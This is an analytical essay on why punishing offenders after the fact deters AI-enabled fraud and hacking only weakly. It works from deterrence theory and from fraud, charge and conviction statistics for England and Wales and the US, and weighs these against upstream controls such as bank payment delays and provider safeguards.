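# Limits of after-the-fact criminal enforcement as a control on AI misuse

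## How the threat of punishment works, and when prevention works better

Criminal enforcement is the control on AI misuse that states already have. Police investigate, prosecutors bring a case and a court punishes the offender, and the prospect of punishment should deter others. Fraud, hacking and making weapons were crimes long before anyone used AI to commit them, so a government that relies on enforcement needs few new rules about AI itself. Some people argue that governments should only punish misuse and leave AI development alone. How well that would work depends on how much the threat of punishment changes what people do. Criminologists and economists have studied this question for decades, mostly with burglars and robbers in mind.

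Suppose a man living abroad uses a language model to pose as a retired woman's bank in messages to her. The messages are fluent and answer her questions, and after a week she transfers 10,000 to an account he controls. Her government can try to find and punish him. It can also try to make the fraud harder to commit, for instance by requiring the company behind the model to refuse such work, or her bank to delay a large first payment to a stranger. A government can do both, but money and political attention are limited, and a government that overrates the threat of punishment will probably neglect prevention.

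### What punishment is for

After-the-fact enforcement means investigating, prosecuting and punishing a person who has already committed an offence. An upstream control is a measure that makes an offence harder to commit or complete. Examples include the bank's delay and the screening of orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Measures that an AI provider uses to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, or to detect attempts to get such help, are usually called safeguards. Safeguards are much less effective for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

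Deterrence is the reduction in crime that comes from people's fear of punishment. It is easily confused with incapacitation, which is the crime prevented by keeping offenders in prison. The difference matters greatly for offenders abroad, because deterring them requires only a believable threat, not imprisonment. Retribution is punishment because the offender deserves it. A low rate of capture weakens enforcement more as crime control than as retribution, since a court that sentences one fraudster in a thousand may still do justice in that case. Disruption is police action against criminals' servers, money or reputation, with or without an arrest. It can work against offenders who will never appear in court, but it risks displacement, in which offenders move to another service, method, target or country.

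Punishment might also deter the person punished from offending again. Criminologists call this specific deterrence, and the evidence for it is poor. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that prison, compared with sentences served outside prison, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it. So if punishment is to prevent much more crime than it does by keeping offenders locked up, it has to deter people the police have not caught.

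### Punishment as a price

The standard account of how the threat of punishment might deter crime comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker set aside theories of criminal character and treated the offender like anyone else who makes a choice under uncertainty. A person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their basic motives are the same.

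Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence (including any thrill), p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U is the value that the person places on each outcome. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, U is just the amount of money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Leaving aside what he could earn honestly, such a person offends when Y is greater than pf, that is, when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by its cost. A prison term enters the sum as the earnings that the prisoner loses plus the value he places on his lost freedom and comforts, so the same sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

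The usual name for p is certainty, and for f, severity. Becker's p rolls a good deal into one number. As Nagin points out, certainty is really a product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the criminal process. For a fraud by a stranger in another country, it makes sense to split it like this:

p = P(reported) × P(identified) × P(within reach) × P(convicted)

with each chance taken among the cases that survived the stage before.

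The victim has to report the fraud. Investigators then have to establish who carried it out, which is called attribution, to the high standard a criminal trial requires. The court also has to be able to get hold of the offender. That often requires extradition, as well as mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another for evidence in a criminal case. Both fail if the offender lives in a safe haven, a country that will not or cannot prosecute or extradite people who attack victims abroad. Finally, the court has to convict. Criminologists call the loss of cases along the way attrition. One common measure of it is the charge rate, the share of recorded offences for which the authorities charge or summons a suspect.

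Some invented numbers show how quickly the product shrinks. Suppose that victims report 15% of such frauds, that police identify the offender in 10% of the reported cases, that 30% of the identified offenders are within reach, and that courts convict 80% of those. Then

p = 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0036

or 0.36%, which is one conviction for every 278 frauds. To outweigh a gain of 10,000, the penalty would have to cost the offender 10,000 ÷ 0.0036, or about 2.8 million. These values are purely illustrative, and measured rates differ by country and by crime. The structure is what matters, and it becomes clearer if one stage at a time is made perfect while the others stay as they are.

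| Stage | Illustrative chance | Penalty needed if this stage alone were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 15% | about 420,000 |
| Identified | 10% | about 280,000 |
| Within reach | 30% | about 830,000 |
| Convicted | 80% | about 2.2 million |

If prosecutors won every case, the necessary penalty would fall only from 2.8 million to 2.2 million. Perfect attribution would reduce it far more, but the penalty would still have to be 28 times the gain.

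Imposing the 2.8 million would be a version of a remedy from the economics of civil liability. *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law* (Van den Bergh and Visscher, 2008) explains that when wrongdoers often escape, a court can restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by the reciprocal of the probability of conviction, which gives a multiplier of 278 in the invented case. The paper also explains that the remedy often fails because many wrongdoers are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay the full sum, and multiplying the damages makes this problem worse. A person who has only 20,000 has no more reason to fear a judgment for 2.8 million than one for 20,000.

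Prison is the usual punishment for offenders who cannot pay, but the penalty it can impose is limited too. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (2011) used a randomised bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that the typical felony defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. At that rate, a penalty worth $2.8 million is equivalent to nearly 700 years in prison. The conversion is crude, because what a defendant would pay depends on what he has, and there is no reason to assume that the fortieth year in prison is as bad for him as the first. Even if freedom were worth ten times as much to him, the sentence would be almost 70 years for one fraud of 10,000.

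Few offenders are likely to commit just one fraud, and repetition raises the chance of being convicted at least once. Someone who commits 500, each with an independent 0.36% chance of conviction, has about an 84% chance of at least one conviction, and prison would then stop him for a while. Repetition does less for deterrence, because the gains add up along with the risk, and 500 such frauds bring in 5 million. The chances are also far from independent, because whether an offender is within reach depends mostly on where he lives, and he probably lives in the same place for all 500. If the invented 30% holds for offenders in general, three in ten face a 1.2% chance of conviction per fraud and the other seven face none unless they move, so no offender actually faces the average risk of 0.36%.

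People are deterred by the risk of punishment they believe they face, which may differ from the actual risk. They form this belief partly from experience. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) stress that this includes people's experience of avoiding punishment and of seeing others avoid it, which researchers had tended to overlook. At a rate of one conviction per 278 offences, a fraudster and his friends would have plenty of experience of avoiding punishment.

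### Certainty against severity

Doubling the probability of conviction (p) deters Becker's risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the punishment (f). But raising p takes more police, judges and juries, while raising f seems to take only a vote in the legislature. Becker concludes that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the state would minimize its losses by letting p fall close to zero and raising f until the threat was big enough. He thought this was a promising explanation of why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them harshly.

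He also knew that people with experience of the courts generally believed the opposite, that changing the probability of conviction matters more than changing the punishment. In his model this can be true only if offenders like risk. Compare a 10% chance of losing 1,000 with a 1% chance of losing 10,000. The expected loss is 100 either way, but someone who likes risk prefers the second gamble, so a state that makes punishment less likely but more severe makes crime more attractive to him. Another explanation doesn't require offenders to like risk. Nagin notes that arrest itself brings harms, such as the censure of friends and family or the loss of a job, and that these follow from getting caught, largely regardless of the sentence.

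Nagin identifies five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, but their results differ. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records. Raphael and Ludwig compared the city's gun homicides with those of similar cities and found no apparent effect. Lee and McCrary followed criminal records in Florida across the eighteenth birthday, when offenders move from juvenile courts to the harsher adult ones, and found a drop in offending too small to distinguish from zero. Hjalmarsson found that teenagers do know about this change. Young men's estimates of their own risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points at the age of majority, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. Helland and Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20% lower among people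 with two strikes than among similar people with one, though they estimated that the cost of imprisoning third-strikers for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

The strongest response came from a very modest threat. In a randomised trial of people who had failed to pay court-ordered fines, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that the imminent prospect of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Unlike the others, this threat was nearly certain. It was also unpleasant, and Nagin says that certainty without some distasteful consequence would deter nobody. He reads the five studies together as showing that the early part of a punishment provides most of the deterrence, and that adding years to an already long sentence adds little and possibly nothing.

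The evidence that certainty matters comes mostly from changes in policing that were not responses to the crime rate. In the starkest case, the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, and robbery and other street crimes rose sharply. In Washington, D.C., crime fell around the National Mall on days when terrorism alerts brought out more officers. In a randomised experiment by Sherman and Weisburd, doubling patrols at places with a lot of crime cut calls to the police about crime by 6% to 13%. All these changes affected the chance of getting caught. There are almost no studies of later stages, such as the chance of prison after an arrest, which is why Nagin narrows the old principle to say that the certainty of *apprehension* deters.

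Denmark also provides unusually clean evidence on the effect of identification alone. In 2005 the Danish police gained the power to take DNA from anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of 18 months or more, and within months the share of charged people in the national database rose from 4% to almost 40%. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, compared people charged before and after the change and found that registration cut reoffending in the first year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42%. However, a database affects recorded crime both by deterring people and by helping the police catch more of those who offend anyway. To separate the two effects, Anker and her colleagues looked at charges filed so soon after the offence that a DNA match could not have helped, so any fall in those charges had to come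 from deterrence. They estimated that a 1% rise in the probability of detection (from 20% to 20.2%, say) reduces crime by about 2.7% over three years.

That is a large effect, and it is encouraging for anyone who would rather pay for investigators than prisons. But we can't safely assume it would apply to the man who defrauded the retired woman. The Danes in the study had already been charged once and could be found again by the police, and the offences they gave up were property, weapon and violent crimes, where an offender may leave DNA at the scene. The policing studies are similarly limited because they concern patrols that offenders can see, and when Denmark lost its police in 1944, fraud was among the crimes that changed less.

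The reviews agree more about how certainty and severity of punishment rank as deterrents than about how much either one deters. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for lawmakers from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) is more cautious. It finds the economic evidence for deterrence mixed, with considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to decent legal jobs, and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Mears and Stafford go further and say that it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishments deter at all. They criticize researchers for usually studying certainty on its own, when every real punishment also has some severity and some speed, and the effect of each may depend on the others.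 For example, greater severity might have some effect on average but almost none when certainty is low.

Lengthening sentences for AI-enabled crime is a likely political response, but it may add little deterrence if they are right about that. At a 0.36% chance of conviction, doubling a sentence doubles a very small expected punishment. This is the most favourable estimate of the effect, and the empirical studies suggest the true effect would be smaller. Raising the certainty of punishment is more likely to work, but that means raising it at the stages where it is low. When a crime crosses a border, the victim's own police do not control some of those stages.

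Nagin distinguishes between police as apprehension agents, who catch people after a crime, and police as sentinels, whose presence makes a would-be offender decide against it. He believes that most of the deterrence from policing comes from sentinels. There is little evidence that faster responses to calls or better detective work raise the risk of apprehension much, in many cases because the offender left long before anyone called. A patrol car outside a shop works by spoiling an opportunity. Nagin, Solow and Lum model this mathematically in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, with offenders who look over a range of opportunities and decide which to take. Seen that way, deterrence is more like an upstream control than it looks, because a bank's delay on a large payment also spoils an opportunity, without anyone needing to know who the offender is.

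### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

When should the state step in, then? Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, distinguishes three times at which it can. It can prevent an act outright, as when it fences in a reservoir or refuses a licence to a nuclear plant. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers although there has been no fire. Or it can wait for harm and impose a sanction then, which is how the law deals with most accidents. In the fraud case, a safeguard that refuses to write the messages acts before the offence. A prosecution for sending them comes after the act, and a prosecution that begins when the woman notices that her money has gone comes after the harm. (Prison is an odd case in this scheme. As a sanction it looks back to the last crime, and as incapacitation it prevents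 the next one.)

Shavell's answer depends on information, the effectiveness of sanctions and administrative cost. Of these, effectiveness is closest to Becker's work. Sanctions work badly when offenders are hard to identify, which makes punishment unlikely, or when offenders have little to lose, which limits how large the punishment can be. When both problems are bad enough, the state does better to prevent the act. In Shavell's example, a person who pollutes a reservoir would be difficult to catch, so the best method may be to put a fence around the water.

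He illustrates the problem of small assets with numbers. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000, for an expected harm of 100, and brings the person who does it a benefit of 50. The expected harm exceeds the benefit, so the state should want to discourage the act. If the state waits for harm, the person faces a sanction only one time in ten. The sanction must then be at least 500 to outweigh the benefit, and it won't deter someone who owns less than that. If the state instead imposes a sanction of 100 that is sure to follow the act itself, it will deter anyone who has at least 50 to lose, which is a tenth of the assets needed when the state waits for harm.

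Shavell assumes, though, that the sanction for the act is certain. If the chance of punishment is instead 0.36%, as in the fraud example, a person who stands to gain 50 needs assets of about 14,000 before a sanction for the act will deter him, and about 140,000 before a sanction for the harm will. Punishing the act is still the better option, but neither works well, and a fence begins to look attractive even if it is expensive and has holes in it.

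The size of the possible harm matters for the same reason. Shavell suggests that the state regulates fire safety, food and nuclear power in advance largely because the harm can exceed everything those responsible own, and sometimes because the harm would be hard to trace to them. The harm from a biological attack would far exceed what the attacker owns and would be extremely hard to trace.

The best theoretical argument for waiting until an act does harm is that preventing or punishing it earlier requires the state to know that it is dangerous, and the person doing it often knows better. Shavell imagines someone who leaves a live wire exposed. If the state cannot tell how likely anyone is to step on it, it can hardly set a sensible penalty for the exposure, whereas an injury is evidence of danger that no official had to predict. He similarly argues that a state that cannot tell which of the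 people carrying guns will threaten somebody may do best to allow carrying and punish those who brandish the weapon. The argument reverses when the state knows more than the individual. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer does not, the threat of a penalty for harm will not make him more careful, so it makes sense to ban the product or, where that is practical, just tell him.

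Much AI misuse resembles the gun case, in that a harmful request looks the same as an innocent one. A scammer and an honest bank may both ask a model for a polite message asking a customer to confirm a payment. The model's provider sees the request and has to guess its purpose, whereas a court can learn the purpose after the victim has lost her money. A safeguard strict enough to stop the scammer would also refuse many honest users. For requests like these, the information condition favours later intervention, which supports people who want governments to regulate the use of AI and leave the models alone. Their argument is weaker where the dangerous act looks different from the innocent one. An order for the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, for example, has few everyday explanations.

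The administrative cost of prevention depends mainly on the technology available. Fencing a reservoir costs less than surrounding it with police officers. The state could prevent bad driving by seating an officer beside every driver, but Shavell calls this absurdly expensive, so the state fines people instead. Waiting for harm saves money because most dangerous acts cause none, and the courts never have to deal with them. Shavell guesses that a system which tried to judge all careless behaviour would face at least a thousand times as many cases as accident law does now. He also observes that regulators tend to control things that are easy to check, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and leave alone things that would need constant watching, such as how people use their barbecues. With software, a provider can automatically check every request at little cost per request. The main remaining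 burden comes from mistakes, and much of it falls on honest users.

For the fraud from abroad, the weakness of sanctions is a reason to act early, the provider's ignorance of the purpose is a reason to act late, and cost depends on the particular control. Shavell's theory identifies these factors but gives no weights for them, and he describes much of his own discussion as "frankly conjectural". The theory does suggest asking who has the information, and a control that acts before the harm need not be run by the AI company. A model's provider may be unable to tell a fraudulent message from an honest one when the bank can see that a customer of forty years is sending her savings to an account she has never paid before.

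### Attempts and possession

After-the-fact enforcement follows an offence, but the offence need not have caused harm. Courts punish people who shoot and miss, and people who carry certain concealed weapons without using them. Shavell explains this with the same reasoning as in the example of the 50 and the 500. Many criminals own little and most of them escape punishment, so a threat that applied only to those who succeeded in doing harm would be far too weak. The state therefore extends the threat to acts with a high expected harm, but does not extend it to every risky act. A person who carries a pocket knife, or whom the police find at a very early stage of a plan, may well face no penalty, because the expected harm is small or officials cannot judge it.

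The man abroad might therefore be guilty of an attempt even if the woman had grown suspicious and kept her money. Where it is a crime to possess tools for fraud, police who found his scripts and list of targets could charge him before he had written to anyone. Such offences are the closest criminal law comes to an upstream control, but they suit some forms of AI misuse better than others. Carrying a concealed weapon is a workable offence because the weapon is some evidence of what its owner may do. A language model on a laptop is evidence of almost nothing, so a possession offence has to cover something more specific, such as the list of targets.

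Moving the offence earlier also does not make the offender easier to identify or reach. An attempt is probably less likely to be reported than a completed fraud, because nobody has lost money and many recipients will have deleted the messages. Often the only party with both a record of what happened and a reason to pass it on is the one that ran the upstream control, such as the bank that held the payment or the AI provider whose safeguard caught the request.

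## How few offences end in a sentence, and where cases are lost

In England and Wales, fraud leads to a conviction even less often than in the invented example of one conviction per 278 frauds. The British government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (Home Office, 2026) estimates that individuals there suffered 4.15 million frauds in the year to September 2025. In the same year the courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud, about one for every 1,140 frauds.

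The ratio is crude. Fraud cases take so long to reach court that most of the people sentenced in 2025 had probably offended in earlier years. Some had defrauded businesses, and the 4.15 million figure excludes frauds against businesses. A separate survey put frauds against UK businesses with employees at about 6 million a year, and adding those takes the ratio to roughly one in 2,800. For policy, the exact ratio matters less than the stage at which cases drop out, because appointing more judges does not help with cases that police never investigate.

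### From offence to report

The 4.15 million comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers ask a sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* found that victims reported only one in seven frauds in the year to September 2024, and one in fifteen computer misuse offences, which are mainly hacking and viruses. Victims reported 36% of the other crimes in the survey's headline count, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* (2026).

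The true share may be lower than one in seven. Action Fraud, the national reporting service until December 2025, logged 299,046 frauds in the year to March 2025, or one for every 14 in the survey. Some victims report to another body, such as their local police, and those reports do not always reach the national service.

A lot of under-reporting is probably harmless. The Office for National Statistics found that in 79% of the frauds in the survey for the year to March 2025, the victim had no contact with the offender. About 3 million of that year's 4.2 million frauds involved a loss. In 70% of those, the loss was under £250, and in 70% the victim got all the money back. Someone whose bank has already refunded £60 has little reason to report the fraud. Reported frauds are much larger, with an average loss of £10,300 per report to Action Fraud, compared with £318 in the banking industry's figures.

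So the ratio of one in 1,140 counts a stolen card number the same as a stolen pension. If we count only losses of £10,000 or more, the survey implies about 75,000 frauds in the year to March 2024 but only about 30,000 a year later, and its estimates of such rare events are unreliable. If everyone sentenced had committed one of these large frauds, there would be one sentence for every 8 to 21 of them. That is the highest rate the figures allow, and the real one must be lower because the courts also sentence people for small frauds.

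Small unreported frauds still matter to investigators, because one person may be responsible for a thousand losses of £60. Detectives can only spot the pattern if enough victims report their losses.

### From report to charge

The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025) covers the next few stages. Staff at the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, part of the City of London Police, searched the reports for viable leads, linked offences that seemed to share a suspect, and referred the promising ones to a police force, usually a local one. The table gives the numbers for the year to March 2025, with the survey estimates in the top row.

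| Stage | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated offences against individuals | 4.2 million | 692,000 |
| Recorded offences, including those against businesses | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences referred to a police force | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences for which police charged or summonsed a suspect | 5,530 | 61 |

The rows do not follow a single set of cases, since a charge in 2025 may concern a fraud from 2022. They also count offences, and one defendant may account for hundreds. Even so, most recorded cases clearly ended at the bureau, which referred only about 4% of them.

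Even that 4% depends heavily on one investigation. Fraud referrals doubled from 24,870 the year before, but the increase included a very large case referred to London's Metropolitan Police. Referrals to that force rose from 4,834 to 27,832, while referrals to all other forces rose by only 14%.

The charge rate for fraud depends heavily on what counts as a recorded fraud. The 5,530 charges were 0.45% of the 1,225,778 recorded frauds. But three quarters of those records came from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, which pass on reports from banks and other members. Until December 2025 the authorities classified these reports as intelligence rather than crimes. As a share of the 299,046 frauds reported to Action Fraud, the charge rate was about 1.8%. That is an upper limit, because some of the charges will have come from the industry reports.

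Police closed 42,847 fraud offences that year. They charged or summonsed someone in 13% and closed 29% because they had identified no suspect. In another 43%, they had identified a suspect but faced what the Home Office calls evidential difficulties, which include victims who do not support further action. So once a force takes on a fraud, it is more likely to identify a suspect but fail to build a case than to fail to identify a suspect. This probably doesn't hold for all the frauds that the bureau screened out, because they lacked leads.

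Computer misuse looks worse at almost every stage. Police closed 68% of these offences without identifying a suspect, largely because hackers are hard to trace. The 61 charges, down from 147 the year before, amount to one for roughly every 11,000 offences in the survey. Between April 2020 and March 2025, 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, reached a first court hearing, or about 200 a year. That doesn't quite match the police figures, perhaps because other agencies also investigate hacking and do not have to report their outcomes to the bureau.

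There are no newer charge figures for fraud or computer misuse. The police replaced Action Fraud with a new system in December 2025, and the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out both during the switch.

### In court

The Home Office says that an average of 82% of fraud prosecutions over the past five years ended in a conviction. Even if the courts had convicted every defendant, the number of people sentenced would have risen by about a fifth, from 3,631 to about 4,430, or from one per 1,140 offences to one per 940.

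The 82% may be slightly off. In *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the Ministry of Justice advises against dividing convictions by prosecutions, because a court may convict someone in a later year, or of a different main offence. If the Home Office calculated its figure that way, the true rate could be higher or lower. But even if it were only 70%, raising it to 100% would still leave about 800 frauds for each person sentenced.

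A high conviction rate also reflects which cases prosecutors choose to bring. Prosecutors who bring only strong cases will win most of them. If they took more chances, they would convict more people overall but lose a larger share of trials. The government plans to let judges try the most complex fraud cases without a jury, which may well speed up these cases but won't increase the number of defendants.

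Fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, while the survey estimate of fraud rose by 32% between the years ending March 2017 and March 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but a fraud now appears to be about a third as likely to lead to a prosecution as it was a decade ago.

Fraud cases that do lead to a charge take more than 626 days to reach one, compared with 80 days for the average case. The Home Office blames growing volumes of digital evidence and outdated legislation. A suspect may go on offending during those 20 months or more. If the speed of punishment affects deterrence, as Mears and Stafford suspect it may, the delay also weakens the deterrent against fraud.

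### Burglary and car crime

Charge rates are also low for crimes committed without a computer. In the year to March 2025, 4.7% of the residential burglaries recorded by police in England and Wales led to a charge or summons, as did 2.4% of vehicle offences. The Home Office reports that these rates rose slightly the following year, to 5.0% and 2.8%, but police still closed 72% of the burglaries and 83% of the vehicle offences without identifying a suspect. Compared with the rate for vehicle offences, the charge rate of up to 1.8% for frauds reported by the public is not unusually low.

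This is a fair objection to using charge rates to argue that policing cannot control AI misuse. The 2.4% is not a reason for the police to stop investigating car thieves. Theft also became less common while charge rates were low, with the survey estimate falling by 29% between the years ending March 2016 and March 2026. Over the same decade, the charge rate for all offences with a direct victim (other than fraud and computer misuse) dropped from 11.1% to 4.6%, then recovered to 7.3%. A rising risk of punishment therefore cannot explain the fall in theft, but better locks and car security may be part of the explanation. If so, this suggests that a country can reduce crime without catching many of the people responsible.

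Under-reporting widens the difference between fraud and other crime. If victims report 36% of other crimes and police charge someone in 7.3% of those, about 2.6% of offences lead to a charge. For fraud, the equivalent is 5,530 charges out of 4.2 million offences, or 0.13%. The comparison is rough because the survey and the police count slightly different sets of crimes, but the twentyfold gap is too large for that to explain. Much of the gap comes from small card frauds that nobody asked the police to solve. The other important difference is that a burglar, unlike a fraudster, has to come to the house, so he is within reach of the local police at least during the offence.

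### An American estimate from 2018

*To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the think tank Third Way, estimated that 0.3% of reported cybercrimes in the United States led to an arrest. No official figure existed, so the estimate combines data from several sources, mostly for 2016.

State and local agencies reported 581 arrests for hacking, and the Secret Service reported 251 for cybercrime. The FBI no longer published a separate arrest figure, so Eoyang and her colleagues assumed that it had made about as many arrests as in 2014 (105) or 2015 (49). They gave the total as 871 to 927, although the numbers they list add up to 881 to 937. The difference barely affects the result. They then divided the total by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2016, which gives about 0.3%. They also assumed that only one victim in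 six reports the crime, which lowered the rate to 0.05%, or one arrest for every 2,000 offences.

The arrests are mainly for hacking, while the complaints include a great deal of ordinary online fraud. An arrest for online fraud may well be recorded as fraud rather than hacking, in which case the estimate includes the complaint but misses the arrest.

A defensible choice of denominator can make the rate six times higher. Eoyang and colleagues say that as many as 193,700 of the complaints could credibly count as serious attempts at a breach, and using that number raises the rate to just under 0.5%. Their separate figures for identity theft, personal data breaches, ransomware and malware total 49,907 complaints, and using only those raises it to about 1.8%. The 581 arrests also came from 6,849 agencies, and the count excludes any made by agencies outside the reporting system.

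Arrest figures also make enforcement look better than it was, because not every arrest leads to a conviction. The FBI reported only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had developed using complaints to the center.

The paper contrasts its 0.3% with the share of crimes that American police clear, which was about 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. But a clearance rate counts solved cases rather than arrests, and one arrest can solve many cases. If police arrest one hacker who has 500 victims, Third Way's method counts one arrest against 500 complaints, while a clearance rate might count 500 solved cases. The estimate is good evidence that arrests for hacking were rare in 2016, but it can't support a precise rate, and it is too old to be much evidence about enforcement now.

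### Risk per offence and risk per offender

The hacker with 500 victims is a reminder that repeat offenders face a higher risk than any rate per offence suggests. For fraud in England and Wales, the average yearly risk is

chance of a sentence = frauds per offender × people sentenced ÷ total frauds

With 3,631 people sentenced and 4.15 million frauds, everything depends on how many frauds the average offender commits in a year.

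| Frauds per offender per year | Implied number of offenders | Share sentenced in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,150,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 415,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 41,500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4,150 | 87% |

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. The last row seems unlikely, if only because it would mean that the courts sentence nearly every fraudster every year. If each offender commits 100 frauds, about 9% of offenders are sentenced in a year, and someone who carried on for five years would have a 37% chance of being sentenced at least once. Many people would hesitate to take that risk. Including frauds against businesses cuts the 9% to just under 4%. Accounting for gangs cuts it further, because several people may work on each fraud, so there are more offenders for the same number of offences.

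As in the invented example, the average hides the difference between offenders at home and abroad. According to the Home Office, more than two thirds of fraud cases have an international element. That doesn't always mean the offender is abroad, but suppose that two thirds of the 41,500 are, and that none of them ever comes before an English court. All 3,631 sentences then fall on the remaining 13,800 or so, who face a risk of about 26% a year. Hiring more detectives at home could raise that risk, but the risk for offenders abroad would stay at zero.

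The risk is probably uneven among offenders at home, too. In some frauds, the offender is easy to identify. The Home Office describes an online retailer that won 590 civil claims against people who had abused its returns policy, and a shop generally knows where it sent the goods. Someone who runs hundreds of conversations under false names is much harder to find. If the courts mostly sentence offenders who are easy to identify, the prolific ones face a lower risk than the table suggests.

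### Would more police close the gap?

Third Way attributed the lack of arrests to an American effort to catch hackers that was "uncoordinated, under-resourced, and under-prioritized". It argued that the country relied too much on building better defences, which a determined attacker eventually gets through, and should put far more into pursuing the people responsible. On this view, the low rates result from choices that a government could reverse.

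Some of the English evidence suggests that enforcement can improve. Fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, so the system once handled more than twice as many. The charge rate for other crimes with a direct victim has risen by more than half since its low point in 2022, which shows that police can improve on a poor record fairly quickly. Fraud enforcement has also begun to grow again. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's work against organised crime, said in March 2026 that open fraud investigations had risen by 75% in three years and convictions by 27%. It gave no starting figures, so the absolute increases are unclear. But cases take 20 months to reach a charge, so many of the new investigations have probably not had time to produce a conviction, and the extra effort may eventually raise convictions by more than 27%.

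Fraud has also grown. The survey estimate rose by about 40%, from 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 to 4.5 million in the year to June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics, though the starting point was low. Convictions per fraud may therefore have fallen even though the number of convictions rose.

Staffing has not kept up with recorded crime either. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Forbes Solicitors, which found that recorded fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88% in five years while specialist police staff grew by 31%. There are now 448 recorded offences for each staff member, up from about 311 in 2020. These numbers overstate the pressure. The Office for Statistics Regulation explains that reports from UK Finance increased substantially between 2022 and 2024 because the industry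 pushed to share more intelligence, and probably not because fraud rose. Most recorded offences also never reach an investigator. If forces receive about 4% of them, each person gets about 18 a year, a heavy but not absurd load for complex cases.

If fraud prosecutions returned to their 2015 level and sentences rose in proportion, the courts would sentence about one person for every 500 frauds. To sentence one for every 100, they would have to sentence 41,500 people a year, more than eleven times as many as now. For comparison, the courts in England and Wales convicted 236,300 people of all the more serious (indictable) offences combined in the year to March 2026. If the number sentenced grew at the pace the National Crime Agency reports, 27% every three years, it would reach 41,500 in about 30 years, and that would be one for every 100 frauds only if fraud stopped growing in the meantime.

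Supporters of more enforcement can reply that courts don't need to sentence one person for every 100 frauds. If a few prolific offenders commit most of them, police should target those offenders, because each success would prevent hundreds of frauds. This is a good argument for using specialist teams against groups based in Britain. The National Fraud Squad, for example, uses intelligence to pick out the most serious offenders and doesn't depend on working through complaints one by one. The argument is too optimistic where the offenders live abroad.

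AI makes it harder for investigators to keep up with the volume of offences. The Home Office says criminals already use language models to write convincing phishing messages and to send more of them. Offenders can increase their output by running more software, but an investigation still needs detectives, lawyers and court time. Police can use AI too, and the government hopes it will save millions of hours by speeding up work such as the disclosure of evidence. That would help with the cases police already have, but not with crimes that victims never report or suspects who live where police can't reach them.

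The British government plans to expand enforcement, but says in its strategy that "enforcement against perpetrators alone will not prevent the widespread harm" from online fraud and high-volume cybercrime. It has set aside more than £250 million for 2026 to 2029, including £31 million for a new Online Crime Centre, where police, intelligence agencies and companies will share data to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites.

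## Identifying the offender and proving intent

An investigation can fail because investigators never identify a suspect, as happens in most hacking cases in England and Wales, or because they cannot prove the case against one. They have to connect the attack to a machine, the machine to an account and the account to a person. They then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this person committed the offence with whatever knowledge or intention the law requires.

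### From the attack to the person

In the fraud against the retired woman, investigators might trace the messages on her phone to an internet address, and the address to a server in a data centre. The company that owns the server knows which customer rented it, but the customer's name is probably false. Investigators therefore look for something that ties the account to a real person, such as a card payment or a single login from a home connection. If they find it, they have identified a household, and a court will want to know which member of the household was typing.

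Offenders can break any of these links. In TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*, Ken Bagnall, head of the security company Silent Push, says that attackers choose their targets and methods partly by how hard prosecution would be. They rent servers in several countries that don't work together, so no single police force can follow the whole route. Sometimes there is nothing to follow because the victim kept no logs or the internet company has already deleted its own. Many countries do not require companies to keep such data.

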